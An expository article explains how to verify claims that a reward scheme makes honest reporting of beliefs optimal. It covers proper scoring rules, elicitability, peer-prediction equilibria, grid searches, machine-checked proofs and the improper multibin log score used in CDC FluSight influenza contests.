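# Verifying claims that a reward scheme makes honest reporting of beliefs optimal

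## What does it mean to claim that a reward scheme makes honesty pay?

Many institutions reward people for stating what they believe. Meteorologists grade probability forecasts, forecasting websites rank their members, online courses give students credit for marking one another's work, and AI developers train models with rewards that depend on the confidence a model states. The designers of such schemes often claim that honest reporting earns the most, even for a respondent who understands the rules perfectly. Economists call a scheme with this property incentive-compatible, or truthful. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the modern condition, in 1956.

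The respondent holds a belief, such as that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.7, and makes a report that may or may not match it. A formula then turns the report into a reward or a penalty. Only the respondent can observe the belief, so a designer can't reward honesty directly, but can choose the formula so that the honest report is also the most profitable one. An honest report can still be badly wrong, as when a forecaster sincerely gives a probability of 0.7 to something that almost never happens.

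### Proper scoring rules

The simplest schemes deal with events whose outcome everyone eventually learns. They use a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and the observed outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the respondent gave to what happened, and higher is better.

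A respondent does not know the outcome when reporting, so what matters is the expected score: the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the respondent's own belief. Write S(p, 1) for the penalty on a report p if the event happens and S(p, 0) for the penalty if it does not. Someone who believes q and reports p then expects a penalty of

S(p, q) = q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The scoring rule is proper if the honest report has the lowest expected penalty, meaning that S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every belief q and every report p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that no other report ties with the honest one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards instead of penalties, which only reverses the inequality. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper.

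Suppose a respondent believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. Under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between report and outcome, the penalty for an honest report is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The penalty for a report of 1 is 0 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, for an expected penalty of 0.30. If the penalty is instead the absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, the honest report is penalized 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry. Its expected penalty is then 0.42, while that of a report of 1 is still 0.30, so the respondent does better by reporting 1.

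| Report, for a belief of 0.7 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, shown in the right-hand column, raising the report by 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.01 with probability 0.7 and raises it by 0.01 with probability 0.3, so the expected penalty keeps falling until the report reaches 1. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest when the report p is 0.7. For absolute error in general, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. A designer who used absolute error would collect only zeros and ones from respondents who had worked this out.

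The mistake is easy to make because absolute error looks fair, since the penalty shrinks as the report gets closer to the outcome. The forecasting site Metaculus warns users in its *Scores FAQ* about the same flaw in a "naive" score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, or one minus the absolute error. Someone who believes a fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing a six averages about 0.72 under this score by reporting 17%, and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

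A dishonest report with a higher expected reward than the honest one is a profitable misreport, and a single one refutes a claim of truthfulness. Reporting 1 with a belief of 0.7 is a profitable misreport under absolute error, so absolute error is not truthful. The two figures for the Brier score don't prove that it is truthful, because the inequality has to hold for every belief and every report. The formula 0.21 + (p − 0.7)² proves the inequality for a belief of 0.7, and the corresponding formulas prove it for every other belief.

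### Why strictness matters

Suppose a website pays every respondent one dollar, whatever they report. Nobody can gain by lying, so the payment is proper. It is also useless, because a respondent who types random numbers earns the same dollar. Kong (2019) notes in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that flat payments may lead people to answer many questions without trying to be accurate. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* with a score that always equals 1. This score is truthful but has zero "sensitivity", their measure of how much the expected score responds to effort, relative to the score's random spread.

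Ties also occur in widely used scores. The misclassification rate measures how often the outcome that a forecaster called more likely fails to happen. A respondent who believes an outcome has probability 0.7 gets the same score by reporting 0.51 or 0.99. Brehmer and Gneiting call the misclassification rate the most popular performance measure in binary classification, and correct blog posts that had called it improper. It is proper but not strictly proper, and someone who wants to know the respondent's actual probability learns little from it.

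Even strict properness does not determine how much a respondent loses by misreporting. Under the Brier score, a respondent who believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 loses 0.01 in expectation, which few people would notice. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, a proper score remains proper when multiplied by a positive constant, so a designer can increase the loss by scaling up the payments, if the budget allows.

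### How strong the claim is

When a scheme has one forecaster and a public outcome, nobody else's behaviour affects the reward. Many other schemes reward respondents by comparing their reports with other people's, or let the same respondent act several times. In those schemes, "honesty is best" can mean several different things.

The claim may mean that honesty is a dominant strategy, which is game theorists' term for a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Kong's definition also requires honesty to pay strictly more than any other way of answering, except a consistent relabelling of the answers, when a respondent expects at least one peer with related information to tell the truth. This requirement rules out flat payments.

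A weaker claim is that the scheme has a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is each respondent's best choice if all the others are honest. This is the usual aim in peer prediction, which pays respondents by comparing their reports when nobody can check the truth. For example, two diners might each rate a restaurant "good" or "bad" and earn a dollar apiece if their ratings agree. A diner who liked the meal thinks it 80% likely that the other did too, and a diner who disliked it thinks it 60% likely that the other also disliked it. If the other diner is honest, a diner who liked the meal expects 80 cents from an honest rating and 20 cents from a dishonest one, and a diner who disliked it expects 60 cents and 40 cents, so a truthful equilibrium exists. But if both diners always write "good", even without tasting the food, each earns the full dollar, compared with an average of about 73 cents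 under honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) identifies similar equilibria in a standard peer-prediction scheme for yes-or-no answers, in which everyone always reports 0 or everyone always reports 1.

Designers therefore often aim for a truthful equilibrium that pays at least as much as any other. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, call a scheme "focal" if total expected payments are highest in the honest equilibrium. They call it "strongly focal" if each respondent does better when everyone is honest than under any other combination of strategies. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) proposes a related standard, under which universal honesty must pay strictly more than any combination of strategies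 in which someone ignores what they observed. However, Kong and Schoenebeck show that, in certain settings, if the designer doesn't know in advance how people's answers relate, a truthful scheme cannot pay strictly more for honesty than for a systematic swap in which everyone writes "good" for "bad" and vice versa.

These standards can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Honesty can be each person's best choice whatever the others do, even though they might all earn more by departing from it together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kong makes this point and offers a scheme that meets both standards by paying for the statistical association between two people's answers to a set of similar questions. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) adds that one scheme may reach a stronger kind of equilibrium than another only under a stronger assumption, in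 which case it is unclear in theory which scheme is more robust.

Papers define "truthful" differently. Kong and Schoenebeck call a scheme truthful if honest reporting is an equilibrium, however little it pays. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) also requires the honest equilibrium to pay both parties the most. The scheme that pays a dollar for matching ratings is truthful in the first sense but not the second.

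Another variant is approximate truthfulness, where honesty may not be optimal but no alternative beats it by more than a small amount, usually written ε. In one version that Burrell and Schoenebeck describe, ε depends on how accurately the scheme can estimate the statistical relation between respondents' answers. Even a small ε needs to be compared with the expected score a respondent would lose by misreporting. On the Brier scale, an ε of 0.01 is as large as the entire expected loss from reporting 0.8 when one believes 0.7.

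Finally, honesty may be best only for someone who ignores later rounds, whom economists call myopic. The standard case is a prediction market with a market scoring rule, in which traders take turns revising a public probability and each earns the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains that a trader cannot control the old probability, so under a strictly proper score the best single trade moves the market to the trader's own belief. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) notes that this requires traders to disregard how their reports affect their profits from future trades.

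*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) considers traders who do look ahead. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice's last trade will be honest, and their expected profits add up to a fixed sum, so she gains by reducing Bob's. For some combinations of private information, she can do this by withholding some of what she knows in her first trade, while for others immediate honesty remains optimal. *Evidence Markets* (2026) calls the logarithmic version of this market "dominant strategy incentive compatible" for traders who arrive in sequence. That is correct for a trader who acts once and has no stake elsewhere, but it does not cover someone who trades twice, as Alice does.

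### The four parts of a claim

A complete claim specifies a formula, the beliefs respondents may hold, their motives, and the strength of the result. For four of the schemes above, the parts are as follows.

| Formula | Beliefs allowed | Motive assumed | Strength claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Any probability | Lowest expected penalty | Strictly proper |
| A dollar for matching ratings | One's own rating is also the other person's likeliest rating | Highest expected payment | Truthful equilibrium |
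| Kong's association payment | At least one peer has suitably related answers; the questions are alike | Highest expected payment | Honesty best whatever others do, and best paid when all are honest |
| Logarithmic market scoring rule | Any probability above 0 and below 1 | Highest expected profit on the present trade | Honest if the trader ignores later rounds |

A failure can lie in any of the four. Absolute error fails because of its formula, so a claim that it is proper is false. The formula includes everything that happens to the score before it reaches the respondent, so a scheme can be improper even if it uses a proper score. Metaculus averages a forecaster's log-based scores over the life of a question, and some questions can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. Suppose a forecaster gives a launch a 0.2 chance of going ahead on the first day of a ten-day question, and no chance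 after that. If the site averaged only over the days until resolution, the first report would carry full weight after a Yes and a tenth of the weight after a No. The best first-day report would then be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. Metaculus prevents this by counting the days after an early resolution as zeros, so that each day keeps the same weight.

A theorem may be sound and still not apply if respondents hold beliefs it doesn't cover. Even absolute error would make honesty optimal if every respondent were certain one way or the other. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore insist that authors state the set of probability distributions for which a score is proper. In the restaurant example, the scheme worked because an unhappy diner expected the other to be unhappy too. At a famous restaurant, an unhappy diner might still think it 70% likely that the other enjoyed the meal, and would then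 earn an average of 70 cents by writing "good" and 30 cents by being honest. Zhang and colleagues state the condition that excludes such cases. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite an analysis of real data from online courses, which found that this condition probably does not hold when students grade one another, especially where many different grades are possible.

The usual assumption about motives is that respondents care only about their expected score. Risk aversion violates this assumption, and so do outside interests. Kong and Schoenebeck mention people who lie to protect their privacy or to gain some later benefit. The way an organisation converts scores into money can also give respondents a reason to care about something other than the expected score. Suppose an employer pays a bonus only for a Brier penalty below 0.05. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports it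 gets a penalty of at least 0.09 and never wins the bonus, while a report of 0.8 wins it whenever it rains. This could equally be classed as a problem with the formula, since the score remains proper and the bonus creates the incentive to misreport. Zhang and colleagues, who discuss threshold bonuses and letter grades, propose a stricter guarantee, that honesty must offer at least as good a chance of reaching every possible threshold as any other strategy. It would cover anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. They found no existing peer-prediction scheme that meets it without strong assumptions about respondents' information.

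When a claim is too strong, the usual reason is that people have repeated a qualified result without its qualifications. Metaculus keeps them when it describes its tournament prizes. It divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, which is no longer a proper rule in the strict sense. The site says that the method is "effectively proper for the top quartile of forecasters" in a tournament with enough independent questions, and concedes that people with totals near zero might win a tiny amount by exaggerating. To refute this claim, a critic would have to show that a leading forecaster in a tournament with many independent questions could gain more than a tiny amount by misreporting. A misreport that helped only a middling forecaster in a tournament with few questions would not refute it.

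## How can such a claim be checked?

A single profitable misreport refutes a claim of truthfulness, so defending the claim means ruling out all of them. Depending on the scheme, that may take two lines of algebra, a computer search or a long formal proof. For some quantities, no formula can make honesty the unique best report, so any attempt to prove that one does will fail.

### Quantities that no score can elicit

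Designers often ask for one number that summarizes a belief, such as the average sales a shopkeeper expects next month. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if there is a score that makes the true summary the only best report. Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that means and quantiles are both elicitable.

To elicit the mean, the designer can use squared error as the penalty. If the shopkeeper reports x, the expected penalty is the variance of sales plus (x − mean)², which is lowest when x is the mean. To elicit a quantile, the designer charges different rates for forecasts that are too low and too high. Suppose the shopkeeper pays nine cents for every unit by which sales exceed the forecast and one cent for every unit by which they fall short. Raising the forecast by one unit then saves nine cents if sales turn out higher and costs one cent if they don't.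 The expected saving equals the expected cost when sales have a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast, so the best report is the 90% quantile.

No scoring formula can make honest reporting of the variance optimal. Suppose Ann is certain that a share will be worth 0 next year, Ben is certain that it will be worth 10, and Cleo gives each value a 50% chance. The variance is 0 for Ann and Ben and 25 for Cleo. If a formula made honesty optimal, 0 would be the best report for both Ann and Ben. But Cleo's expected penalty for any report is the average of Ann's and Ben's, so 0 would also be the best report for Cleo, even though her true variance is 25.

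The same argument gives a general condition, which Gneiting traces to Kent Osband's 1985 work. If two beliefs have the same true answer, any mixture of them must have that answer too. The mean meets this condition, since mixing two distributions with a mean of 5 gives another with a mean of 5. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that the variance fails it when the two beliefs have different means.

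A designer who wants the variance can ask for more than one number. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, note that the mean of a quantity and the mean of its square are both elicitable, and the variance can be calculated from them. Banks face a similar problem with Expected Shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. It is not elicitable alone, but *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves that, under mild conditions, it is elicitable together with Value at Risk, the quantile at which those worst cases begin.

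A quantity that fails Osband's condition is not elicitable, but a quantity can satisfy the condition and still have no suitable score. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) gives the mode, or most likely value, as an example. The safest way to show that a quantity is elicitable is to produce a score and prove that it works.

### The convex-function theorem

The probability of a yes-or-no event is the mean of an outcome coded 1 or 0, so it is elicitable. A theorem that Chen and Waggoner credit to McCarthy, Leonard Savage, and Gneiting and Raftery determines whether a particular formula elicits it. The theorem is easier to picture with rewards than with penalties, so from here on higher scores are better unless stated otherwise.

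Let R₁(p) be the reward for a report p if the event happens, and R₀(p) the reward if it does not. A respondent who believes q expects

q × R₁(p) + (1 − q) × R₀(p).

For a fixed report p, the graph of this expected reward against the belief q is a straight line from R₀(p) at q = 0 to R₁(p) at q = 1. Each possible report has its own line. Let G(q) be the expected reward of a respondent who believes q and reports it honestly.

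If the rule is proper, no line rises above G at any belief, because someone with that belief could then expect a higher reward by misreporting it. G is therefore the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, which is always convex, meaning that it never bends downward. The line for a report p touches G at p and lies on or below it everywhere else, so it is tangent to G.

The argument also works in reverse. Start with any convex curve G that has a slope G′ at every point, and draw its tangent at p. Pay the respondent the height of the tangent at q = 1 if the event happens, and its height at q = 0 if it does not. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, write these two rewards as

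R₁(p) = G(p) + (1 − p) × G′(p) and R₀(p) = G(p) − p × G′(p).

A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no misreport earns a higher expected reward than an honest report, and the rule is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches the corner without crossing the curve can serve as the tangent. If the scheme uses penalties instead of rewards, the curve is concave, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states the theorem in that form.

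For example, take G(p) = p² − p, which has slope 2p − 1. The formulas give a reward of −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

A designer who checks only that G is convex can wrongly conclude that a scheme is proper. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that absolute error has the same honest curve as a common version of the Brier score but is improper. At p = 0.7 the tangent to the curve has a slope of 0.8, but the line for a report of 0.7 has a slope of 0.4, so it crosses the curve. As a result, someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting honestly and 0.46 for reporting 0.7.

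Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that any rule that is proper for a limited set of beliefs, such as whole percentages, can be extended to one that is proper for all mixtures of those beliefs. A designer therefore gains no essentially new formulas by assuming that respondents hold only certain beliefs.

### A derivative test for two rewards

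Many schemes ask for an answer and a confidence c that the answer is right, then pay f(c) if it is right and g(c) if it is wrong. If both rewards change smoothly with c, anyone who can differentiate them can check whether the scheme is proper. Setting f = R₁ and g = R₀ and differentiating Chen and Yu's formulas gives

f′(c) = (1 − c) × G″(c) and g′(c) = −c × G″(c).

The second derivative G″ is never negative for a convex curve. The test therefore has two parts, which must hold for every c between 0 and 1:

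c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0, and f′(c) ≥ 0.

If both conditions hold, the expected reward of a respondent who believes q changes at a rate of G″(c) × (q − c) as the stated confidence c rises. This rate is never negative when c is below q and never positive when c is above q, so no report has a higher expected reward than c = q. If f is also not flat over any interval, the rule is strictly proper.

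| Reward | f(c), if right | g(c), if wrong | c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, as a reward | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0 | Strictly proper |
| Log | ln c | ln(1 − c) | 0 | Strictly proper |
| Linear | c | −c | 2c − 1 | Improper |
| Brier with the wrong sign | (1 − c)² | c² | 0 | Improper, because f falls as c rises |

The linear reward equals the stated confidence if the answer is right and minus the stated confidence if it is wrong. A respondent who is 70% confident expects 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28 from honestly reporting 0.7, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 from reporting 1.

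The last row shows why the test needs its second part. The equation holds there only because honesty is the worst possible report, and the expected reward is flat at a minimum as well as at a maximum. In *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) call a rule "weakly proper" if the expected reward is flat at the honest report, and do a separate check before calling it proper.

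The test treats the answer as fixed. If the respondent also chooses the answer, as an AI model does, the designer must also ensure that a less probable answer never has a higher expected reward.

A direct calculation is sometimes even quicker. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, proves that the Brier score is strictly proper by expanding the expected penalty into (p − q)² + q(1 − q). For a belief of q = 0.7, this is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

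### Searching for profitable misreports

When a formula is too awkward for algebra, a computer can look for counterexamples. The program takes a grid of beliefs, say from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the same grid of reports. For each of the 10,201 pairs, it calculates the expected reward and subtracts the expected reward for reporting honestly. A positive difference means that the respondent would do better by misreporting, and the largest difference measures how much they could gain. For absolute error, the largest gain is 0.125, at beliefs of 0.25 and 0.75.

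A grid search that finds no misreport that beats honesty proves much less, because one may lie between the grid points. For example, *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, includes among its scoring options a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This floor caps the penalty when a forecaster gives the actual outcome almost no chance. The paper shows that the floor makes the score improper, and it restricts its guarantee that honesty is optimal to the Brier score and the log score without a floor.

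Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.0005. If the event happens, the floor gives reports of 0.0005 and 0 the same score. If it does not happen, a report of 0 scores slightly better, so the forecaster should report 0. With natural logarithms, reporting 0 gives a higher expected score than honesty for every belief above 0 and below about 0.0027, as does reporting 1 for beliefs just below 1. A search over a grid with steps of 0.01 would miss the problem because the grid contains none of these beliefs. A grid with steps of 0.001 would reveal it and show that the expected gain from misreporting never exceeds about 0.001.

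Frongillo and Kash prove that if the set of possible beliefs includes all mixtures of its members, as the set of probabilities from 0 to 1 does, a rule is proper whenever no respondent can gain by a sufficiently small misreport. A checker can therefore search only small misreports, but must rule out a gain from them at every belief, not only at those on a grid.

A grid search does amount to a proof in one case, when a website accepts only whole percentages, because the program can then compare all 101 possible reports. For a yes-or-no event, if the honest report has the highest expected score at each of the 101 matching beliefs, a respondent whose belief falls between two percentages will also do best by reporting one of those two. The floored log score passes this check, so the floor would do no harm on such a website.

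Simulation is another option, and is most useful when the expected score is hard to calculate. Survival forecasts are an example, because some patients leave a study before anyone learns how long they live. The tester chooses a process that generates outcomes, gives one forecaster the true probabilities or the true mean, gives others less accurate values, and compares their average scores.

Gneiting did this with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. The "statistician" knew the process and always forecast the true mean, while the "optimist" always forecast 5 and the "pessimist" 0.05. Lower scores are better. Relative error is the error divided by the forecast.

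| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly won on absolute error and the optimist won on relative error, though neither knew anything about the day's price. The pessimist won on absolute error because that measure rewards reporting the median, which in this process is only 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster who knew the process and reported the median scored 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist. The simulation therefore refutes the claim that absolute error rewards honest reports of the mean, but not the same claim about the median.

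Simulated averages also contain noise, which can hide a small gain or create a false one. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 has an average penalty 0.01 higher than if they had reported 0.7, but the difference between the two penalties has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per forecast. The tester needs roughly 340 forecasts before the expected difference is twice the standard error of the simulated average. Gneiting's 0.01 gap between the pessimist and the statistician would be weak evidence without the calculation of the median that explains it.

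### Schemes with several respondents

When a respondent's pay depends on other people's reports, the checker must also specify how the others report. To test for a truthful equilibrium, the checker assumes everyone else is honest and calculates the expected payment from each possible report for each observation the respondent might have made. With ten possible grades, this best-response search takes only 100 calculations.

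Finding the other equilibria takes more work, since a strategy must specify a report for every possible observation. In the example of two diners who each earn a dollar if their ratings match, each diner has four strategies without randomness: report honestly, swap the two ratings, always write "good", or always write "bad". The beliefs in that example imply that each diner likes the meal two times in three. The table gives the average payment in cents.

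| One diner's strategy | Other is honest | Other swaps | Other always writes "good" | Other always writes "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 73 | 27 | 67 | 33 |
| Swap | 27 | 73 | 33 | 67 |
| Always "good" | 67 | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Always "bad" | 33 | 67 | 0 | 100 |

In each column, copying the other diner's strategy pays the most, so there are four equilibria, and two of them pay more than honesty. A best-response search would have shown only that honesty is an equilibrium. With ten grades instead of two ratings, each respondent would have ten billion such strategies, too many to list in a table, but a mathematical proof can replace enumeration. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* classifies every equilibrium of the standard scheme for yes-or-no observations, then uses the result to choose a scoring rule that makes honesty pay best.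 *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares equilibria in several schemes and finds that, when effort is free and nobody checks the answers, always giving the low rating can pay at least as well as honesty.

Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can test a whole family of payment rules at once. For fixed beliefs, the requirement that honesty pay at least as much as a given misreport is a linear inequality in the payments. A solver can find payments that satisfy all these inequalities or show that none exist. At the famous restaurant, an unhappy diner thinks it 70% likely that the other enjoyed the meal, so paying $1 for matching ratings gives the unhappy diner a reason to lie. Suppose a happy diner thinks it 90% likely. If the restaurant instead pays $1 when both write "good" and $4 when both write "bad", an unhappy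 diner expects $1.20 from honesty and $0.70 from lying, while a happy one expects $0.90 and $0.40. Honesty is an equilibrium again, but only if the designer has the diners' beliefs roughly right.

In *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (2015), Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues describe how economists and computer scientists use such programs to design auctions automatically. The method requires a finite list of possible private values, and the description of the auction grows exponentially with the number of bidders. They also describe a test by Ahuva Mu'alem that samples an allocation rule at a limited number of points and can establish only approximate truthfulness.

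Simulated learning can also be used to check whether respondents would reach the honest equilibrium at all. In a common model, the replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Suppose some diners are honest and the rest always write "good". The table implies that honesty earns more only if over five-sixths of the population is already honest. Below that share, honest diners gradually disappear, even though honesty is an equilibrium. The result depends on the learning rule and the starting mix, so a simulation in which honesty survives does not prove that it would survive under a different rule or mix.

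### Machine-checked proofs

Proofs about complicated schemes can run to many pages, and human readers miss errors. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. Barthe and colleagues used such tools to verify a method that turns an ordinary allocation algorithm into a mechanism with a truthful equilibrium. They also produced the first machine-checked proof that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a classic auction design, is truthful.

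The researchers treat truthfulness as a comparison between two runs of a program that calculates one participant's payoff. The participant reports the truth in the first run and anything at all in the second, and the proof must show that the first payoff is at least as high. The researchers wrote the mechanism as code and added annotations. Automated solvers then proved all but three of the required facts, and the researchers proved those three by hand in interactive proof assistants. The hardest was that honest participants' values keep the same statistical distribution after the mechanism transforms them. The proof covers every mechanism that the method can produce because it leaves the original algorithm unspecified.

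Language models have since taken over much of the work. Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates research papers on economics and computation into Lean, a widely used proof language. By July 2026 the system had translated 20 papers, 14 of them Garg's own, in a repository of nearly a million lines. Garg found no fatal mistakes in them, but did find unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. In one case a strict inequality held only if certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1. Another paper titled *EconCSLib* (2026), by Bei and colleagues, describes a separate library of the same name, with over 1,300 theorems and lemmas and a section on truthful mechanisms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the theorem that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximize expected utility.

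Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof that a scoring rule is proper or that a peer-prediction scheme is truthful. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines, so difficulty can hardly explain the lack of a machine-checked version. Machine checking would be more useful for peer-prediction schemes, because their proofs involve several people's beliefs and often estimates from limited data.

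Even a machine-checked proof can establish the wrong statement. Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its premises, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the paper. Garg reports that most errors arise in translating claims into formal statements, for example when the model lists as an assumption what it was supposed to prove. In Garg's project another AI agent checks the translations, but it might repeat the first agent's mistakes, and there had been little human review. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* proposes an automatic test that lists the axioms behind each of its 56 formal declarations. The test exposes hidden axioms but can't determine whether an openly stated assumption is realistic.

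The proof does not cover that last judgment. A Lean proof for the restaurant scheme would still be valid at the famous restaurant, even though the proof's assumption about unhappy diners is false there. The designer needs evidence about the respondents to find out whether assumptions about their beliefs and motives hold.

### Repairing an improper rule

If a check exposes a profitable misreport, the designer can sometimes keep the original formula and make the misreport on the respondent's behalf, which Brehmer and Gneiting call properization. The respondent states a belief, and the scheme calculates the best report for someone who holds that belief and applies the original formula to that report. Lying can't raise the respondent's expected reward, because the scheme would then choose the best report for a belief the respondent doesn't hold.

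Let S be the original penalty and let p* be the best report under S for someone who believes p. Under the repaired scheme, the penalty for stating p is S(p*, 1) or S(p*, 0), depending on the outcome. A respondent who believes q and states p expects a penalty of S(p*, q), which cannot be lower than S(q*, q), because q* is by definition the best report for belief q.

How much the designer learns depends on the original rule. Under absolute error, the best report is always 0 or 1, so the repaired rule is the misclassification rate, and the designer learns only which outcome the respondent thinks is more likely. If the original penalty is the cube of the absolute error, someone who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.60. Every belief has a different best report under this penalty, so the repaired rule is strictly proper.

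The method fails when there is no best report. Suppose forecasters state a mean and a variance, and the penalty is the squared error of the mean divided by the stated variance. A forecaster can always lower the expected penalty by stating a larger variance, so there is no best report to substitute. Brehmer and Gneiting show that capping the stated variance solves this problem, but the repaired rule is equivalent to squared error and does not reward stating the variance honestly.

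Chen and Waggoner apply the same idea to decisions. For example, a respondent states the chance of rain, and the scheme then chooses whether to carry an umbrella and pays according to how well that choice turns out. This gives a proper score for any decision problem in which the scheme can find the best choice for each belief, although finding it may take a lot of computation. The choice must also serve the respondent's actual goal, which may be to win a bonus rather than to get the highest expected score.

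## Which scores in use turned out not to be proper?

For several seasons, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranked teams in its influenza forecasting contest, FluSight, with a score that rewards overconfidence, and the organisers knew it was improper. In medical statistics, by contrast, researchers claimed that a new score was proper, and others refuted the claim with counterexamples.

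### The FluSight influenza contests

Each week of the season, every team submits probabilities for seven quantities. Four are the percentages of outpatient visits due to influenza-like symptoms one, two, three and four weeks ahead, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. The others are the week the season starts, the week it peaks, and the peak percentage.

The ordinary log score counts only the probability given to the observed bin. FluSight used a "multibin" version, which adds the probabilities of the observed bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. In 2015–16, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, the organisers included one bin on either side. They later included one week on either side for the start and the peak, and five bins on either side for the percentages, so that a forecast within half a percentage point counted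 as correct.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, says people favoured this score because it measured accuracy that matters in practice and changed little when officials later corrected the percentages. At least a dozen papers adopted it.

Suppose a forecaster believes that weeks 3, 4 and 5 each have a one-third probability of being the peak. Bracher compares reporting that belief honestly with putting all the probability on week 4.

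| Actual peak | Score for the honest report | Score for 100% on week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | ln(2/3) = −0.405 | 0 |
| Week 4 | ln(1) = 0 | 0 |
| Week 5 | ln(2/3) = −0.405 | 0 |
| Expected score | −0.270 | 0 |

If the peak comes in week 3, the honest forecaster gets credit for the probability placed on weeks 2 to 4 but loses the third placed on week 5. The forecaster who named week 4 gets full credit whether the peak comes in week 3, 4 or 5. This misreport never scores worse than honesty, so even a very cautious forecaster would prefer it.

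Bracher also explains why the problem is general. With one neighbour on each side, the multibin score equals, up to an added constant, the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast in which each week's probability is averaged with those of its two neighbours. Because the ordinary log score is proper, the forecaster wants the blurred forecast to match their belief, and so has to submit a forecast sharper than that belief.

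The report with the highest expected score can be very different from what the forecaster believes. For example, a forecaster might believe that weeks 2 to 6 have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5% and 2.5%. Their best report puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2, the week they consider most likely. Their expected score is −0.256 with this report and −0.417 with an honest one.

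To see whether this matters with real forecasts, Bracher used the national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016–17. He treated each forecast as the team's true belief, calculated the report with the best expected multibin score under that belief, and then scored both the original forecast and the calculated report against what happened.

| Quantity | As submitted | Altered |
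|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Start of season | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Peak percentage | −0.62 | −0.59 |

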